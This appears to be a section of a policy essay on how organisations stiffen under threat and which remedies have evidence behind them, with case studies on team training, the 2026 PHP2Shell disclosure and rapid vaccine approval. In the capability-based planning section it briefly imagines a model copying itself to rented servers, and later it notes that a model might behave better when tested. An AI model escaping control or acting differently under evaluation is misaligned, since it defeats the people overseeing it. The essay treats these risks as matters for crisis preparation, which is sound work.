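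Nielsen, Goldman and colleagues (2007) ran a randomised trial of team training in the maternity wards of 15 hospitals. The training had no detectable effect on how often mothers or babies came to harm. It seemed to speed up emergency caesareans, which began about 21 minutes after the decision in trained hospitals and 33 minutes after it in the others. So the training can change what teams do, but the evidence that it prevents harm is mixed.

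Juniors will not use such training if they expect to be punished for speaking up. Amy Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. She defined psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or questioning the boss. Teams that felt safer asked for help and discussed errors more often, and teams that did so performed better. However, success may also make people feel safe, and Edmondson was not studying teams under threat.

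Kamphuis's experiment with officer cadets is a more direct test. Threat harmed only the teams that had not been trained in who knew what. It was a laboratory exercise, but few studies combine a threat with a remedy.

### Letting the person who knows decide

High-reliability organisations do dangerous work with few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how US aircraft carriers do this. People of higher rank make most decisions on a carrier, but even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can stop flight operations without asking a superior. If a sailor sees a loose tool on the deck while a plane is approaching, finding an officer first could take too long.

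The principle is to give the decision to whoever has the relevant knowledge, and that person may be senior. Katherine Klein and colleagues (2006) observed an American trauma unit where senior doctors let juniors lead the treatment of some patients and took over again when a patient got worse. Control moved upwards under threat, but to people with more expertise. Researchers looking for threat rigidity should therefore check the knowledge as well as the rank of the people who gained control.

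A frontier lab could apply the carrier's rule by letting any engineer who monitors a training run stop it. This would weaken accountability. If a false alarm wasted $2 million of computing time, executives could blame the engineer, and the engineer could say the rule required caution. The lab would need to commit in advance to not punishing honest false alarms, and to name an executive who answers for the rule itself.

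Evidence for this remedy comes mostly from studying organisations that already had good safety records. Aircraft carriers, for example, also have large crews who practise constantly, so the sailor's right to stop a landing may explain only part of their success. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, by Plotnick and Turoff (2014), recommends ways for emergency managers to avoid rigidity, and *Reexamining threat rigidity* proposes high-reliability principles and crew resource management. Both works argue from earlier research and do not test the remedies on threatened organisations.

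### Changing routines before the crisis

Barnett and Pratt (2000), in *From Threat-Rigidity to Flexibility*, proposed that leaders could create a crisis on purpose before a real one arrives. They called this an "autogenic", or self-generated, crisis. A bakery owner, for example, might announce, two years before a supermarket opens nearby, that white bread must make up no more than half of next year's sales. The staff would have to try new products while the shop still had money to pay for mistakes.

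Barnett and Pratt's proposal to prevent rigidity by inventing a crisis is plausible because rigidity should be worst when time and money are short. But they did not test their theory, and an invented crisis could cause the rigidity it is meant to prevent if staff believe in it. Staff who don't believe in it may ignore the next warning.

Separate units can also protect new routines, as Gilbert found at newspapers. In *Structural Differentiation and Ambidexterity*, Jansen, Tempelaar and colleagues (2009) asked what else such units need. To find out which firms both improved existing products and developed new ones, they surveyed the executive directors of 230 private firms about their organisation in 2005 and about their innovations a year later.

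Firms with more separation did more of both (standardised coefficient 0.23). The coefficient fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included four kinds of connection between people and units. Multiplying the two coefficients in each row below shows roughly how much of the original link each connection could explain.

| Connection | Link with separation | Link with innovation | Product |
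|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers who work well together | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Teams and staff who work across units | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Bonuses that depend on the whole firm | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Informal contact between employees | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The four products add up to about 0.12, the amount by which the coefficient fell. The first two connections account for only about 0.08 of the original 0.23, so Jansen and colleagues' conclusion that separation works through those two is too strong. The coefficient's remaining 0.11 might be a real effect that a sample of 230 firms was too small to confirm.

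The practical advice is still reasonable. A firm that opens a separate unit should also have teams that work across the boundary and senior managers who can settle disputes, and it should not expect shared bonuses to replace them. But only about 6% of the 4,000 firms contacted completed both surveys, the directors rated their own companies, and the firms were not necessarily under threat. Separate units duplicate work, since each may need its own engineers, lawyers and sales staff.

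### Bringing divided organisations together

Merrelyn Emery used planning meetings called search conferences as evidence about turbulence. Fred Emery and Eric Trist ran the first one in 1960 for the leaders of two British aircraft-engine makers that had merged.

A search conference typically brings together 20 to 40 people from different parts of a field for two or three days. They review their shared history, discuss outside changes and the future they want, consider what stands in the way, and agree on who will do what. They note disagreements they can't settle and plan around what they have in common. On the bakery's street, the butcher and the café owners might never agree about outdoor tables but discover that they all need a place for delivery vans.

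Three-day conferences could reduce segmentation because people learn one another's plans before making their own. However, most of the evidence comes from people who organised such conferences, and organisations willing to spend three days together may already be unusually cooperative. A plan for AI could also be out of date within months.

With a standing body, institutions don't have to start from scratch in each crisis. Its members already know whom to call, and they can agree beforehand on what they will share. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19. In all three, people built the networks they needed during the crisis instead of before it.

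A standing body can't make its members cooperate. The network of AI safety institutes had existed for less than a year when a new administration in Washington changed US policy. Such bodies can also slow decisions and let each member agency blame the others for a bad policy they all agreed to.

### Planning for an AI crisis without predicting it

An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020. The country's preparations worked badly against COVID-19 because they did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms. Mengesha and colleagues think governments could make the same mistake with AI by ranking threats and preparing for the most likely ones. They propose capability-based planning, an approach from defence in which a government asks what it must be able to do across many possible crises.

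A government would start with a varied set of scenarios. The proposal covers four kinds: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each kind, planners ask three yes-or-no questions, such as whether somebody intended the harm, which give eight possible combinations of answers. They try to find a scenario for every combination so that they don't prepare only for the crises they find easiest to imagine. Of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for emergency planning, 12 concerned terrorism.

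Next, the government lists capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as "contain" and "computing power". For each scenario, assessors ask whether the capability would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and harmful side effects from 1 to 3.

The ratings can then support different strategies. A "no-regret" rule accepts a relevant capability if its effectiveness is at least 2 and its side effects are at most 2. A "decisive-only" rule has the same limit on side effects but requires an effectiveness of 3. The table applies both rules to an invented scenario in which a model has copied itself to rented servers.

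| Capability | Effectiveness | Side effects | No-regret rule | Decisive-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the responsible agencies together | 2 | 1 | Accept | Reject |
| Order the cloud company to cut off the servers | 3 | 2 | Accept | Accept |
| Shut down the national internet | 3 | 3 | Reject | Reject |

In the pilot, getting government institutions to act and arranging joint international action ranked near the top under most rules. A government could therefore begin with these two before its ministers agree on which risks matter most. The exception was the decisive-only rule, under which getting institutions to act passed in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model.

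Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities that the researchers rated, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 ready only about 28% of the time. Closing one gap might therefore make little difference while others remained.

These results are illustrative. The team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and did the rating itself. A full assessment would pair all 65 capabilities with 28 scenarios, and each assessor would rate the 1,820 pairings up to five times each, making up to 9,100 judgements. The method also does not show what a particular government can already do or when it should act.

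Rehearsal could fill part of that gap. By rehearsing the escaped-model scenario, officials could find out who would notice the escape, which agency would take charge, whom that agency would consult and whether it could legally order a shutdown. An exercise might reveal that two agencies each expect the other to call the cloud company. If-then commitments set out what labs should do when a model becomes dangerous, but they largely omit the government's role. Britain already assesses 23 general response capabilities, and in 2026, for the first time, it had critics look for weaknesses in that assessment. It could add AI scenarios to the same exercise.

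### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, a software emergency tested an agreed routine. The developers of PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, had to fix two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on someone else's server. One flaw could occur when a request ran out of memory at exactly the wrong moment.

A developer had seen the first signs of that flaw in 2024, but no repair followed. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), every option risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and the security team, which decided by consensus, could not choose. The team was also short of experts, and nobody had shown that an attack was possible. Work stalled and restarted for months, which the foundation called a "structural failure".

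This was a problem of too many vetoes and too few people, not threat rigidity, because the team did not yet see a grave threat. It saw one on 11 August 2026, when the security firm Calif reported a working attack and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause. Both reports followed a push to examine PHP with AI tools. The team then made the repair its top priority and worked with more outsiders than before. It has also started making decisions by majority. Spreading control more widely would have been the wrong remedy, because the team was held back by needing everyone to agree.

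The developers followed a routine called coordinated disclosure, which keeps the details private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves (PHP Foundation, *A guide for PHP project maintainers*, 2026). The routine restricts information, but the people involved agree on the restriction in advance and it has an end date.

Keeping the PHP vulnerabilities secret allowed ten weeks of preparation. PHP's developers publish source code, which other organisations package for their own users, so a repair has to go through many organisations. In *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure*, Barnes (2026) interviewed a member of the PHP Foundation's security team about the work. Distributors received the repair early, and companies such as Cloudflare prepared filters to block attacks on sites that were slow to update. The team had no direct contacts at some large cloud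 companies, so OpenAI and the security firm Wiz approached those companies. That worked, but it is another example of people building a network during the crisis.

On 20 October, two days before the planned release, somebody posted the flaws' reference numbers and the affected versions on a public forum (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Calif also mistakenly published a video of its attack. PHP's developers had reserved the right to release early, and they moved the date up by a day. They could not publish immediately because the fix was still being packaged, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

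Then Chainguard, a distributor that had received the repair in advance, published it more than six hours before everyone else. Attackers could now find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the decision, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that those reports did not hold up. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports at least one earlier attempt to exploit the flaw, on 17 October. Even so, a few skilled attackers who already knew about the flaw were less dangerous than the thousands who could learn about it from a published repair.

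The leak defeated the routine's main purpose, which was to announce the danger and the repair together. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity team, had to warn organisations in its advisory *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) before it had any technical details. It suggested that those unable to update immediately consider disconnecting their applications from public networks. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, including several covered in Stanciuc's *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (2026).

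Even so, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, found nine days later that the initial wave of mass break-ins many people feared had not happened, and credited the coordination. Arghire had described mass activity soon after the release, but attempted attacks do not necessarily succeed. Whittaker also thought the world had been lucky, because the flaws were hard to exploit. If the leak had come in August, before anyone had written a fix, the routine would have offered much less protection.

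The routine also helped large hosting companies more than people who run their own servers. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP and where to get the fix. A list of their software, made in advance, would have saved them that time. Of 5.1 million internet addresses that appeared to run PHP, at least 758,000, or 15%, used versions that the project no longer updates.

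Speed also had drawbacks. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported on 19 November that the project had fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from an incomplete PHP2Shell fix. In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) asked whether the cybersecurity industry had overreacted. The lack of mass break-ins can't settle that question, because we would see the same result whether the precautions had worked or the danger had been exaggerated.

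### How Britain approved a vaccine so quickly

On 18 November 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech announced the final results of their main COVID-19 vaccine trial. Britain's medicines regulator authorised the vaccine two weeks later, on 2 December.

Regulators usually wait for a complete application before assessing it. The British officials used a rolling review, assessing each batch of laboratory, manufacturing and trial data as it arrived. If four batches each take a month to assess and the last arrives in November, a regulator that assesses them one at a time finishes in March if it waits for all four, but in December if it has already assessed the first three.

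This changed a central routine under severe threat, and control did not simply move to a few leaders. An independent expert commission advised the regulator, and an existing law allowed temporary authorisation in an emergency. Regulators in other countries had been meeting through a standing international coalition since early in the pandemic. The United States and the EU authorised the same vaccine later in December.

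Quick adaptation can also go wrong, as it did in the same pandemic. In February 2020 US laboratories needed emergency authorisation before they could use their own COVID-19 tests, while many of the government's test kits were faulty. On 29 February the Food and Drug Administration let qualified laboratories start testing while they applied. In March it also let companies sell antibody tests without authorisation. Many of these tests proved unreliable, and the agency tightened the rules in May. It adapted quickly all three times, and it was able to reverse the one change that was a mistake.

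An AI regulator could copy the rolling review by examining a model during training, much as embedded evaluators do. But the vaccine regulators had an unusually clear measure of success. Among about 43,000 volunteers, split almost equally between vaccine and placebo, 162 people given the placebo and 8 given the vaccine fell ill with COVID-19, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Regulators can't run a comparable trial to measure how often a new model will evade human control, partly because a model, unlike a vaccine, might behave better when it is being tested.

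### Which remedies have the best evidence?

The table ranks the remedies from the best supported to the least.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew resource management and similar team training | Narrowed information | Trials and experiments: better teamwork, mixed results on harm | Staff time |
| Psychological safety | Narrowed information | Field study of 51 teams | Slower meetings and more false alarms |
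| Separate units with strong connections | Fixed routines | Field survey of 230 firms | Duplicated work |
| Decisions by those with expertise | Concentrated control | Field observation, with little comparison | Weaker accountability |
| Rolling review | Fixed routines | One well-documented case | Work wasted if the product fails |
| Agreed disclosure routines and standing bodies | Segmentation | Cases, some of them failures | Secrecy and slow agreement |
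| Search conferences | Segmentation | Mostly organisers' own accounts | Time, and plans that age quickly |
| Capability-based planning | Segmentation and fixed routines | Proposal with a small pilot | Thousands of expert judgements |
| Deliberate early crisis | Fixed routines | Proposal | False alarms and lost trust |

A remedy can rank low in the table because it is hard to test, even if it works. Researchers can run a trial that trains staff in half the maternity wards, but they can't run a similar trial of a global standing body for AI. The ranking still suggests where to spend cautiously. A government could train its crisis teams now, but it should try capability-based planning on a few scenarios before asking experts for thousands of ratings.

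Some of the remedies also conflict. Psychological safety encourages people to share what they know, while coordinated disclosure requires them to withhold it. Giving experts the final word speeds up a decision, but consulting a standing body slows it down. An institution therefore has to decide in advance which rule applies in an emergency and who can declare that the emergency is over.

Governments could improve the evidence fairly cheaply. A country with 20 agencies that might have to deal with an AI crisis could pick ten at random to rehearse for one every three months. After a year, it could give all 20 the same surprise exercise. Observers who did not know which agencies had rehearsed could then record whom each agency consulted, who made the decisions, and how soon it shared what it knew with the others.
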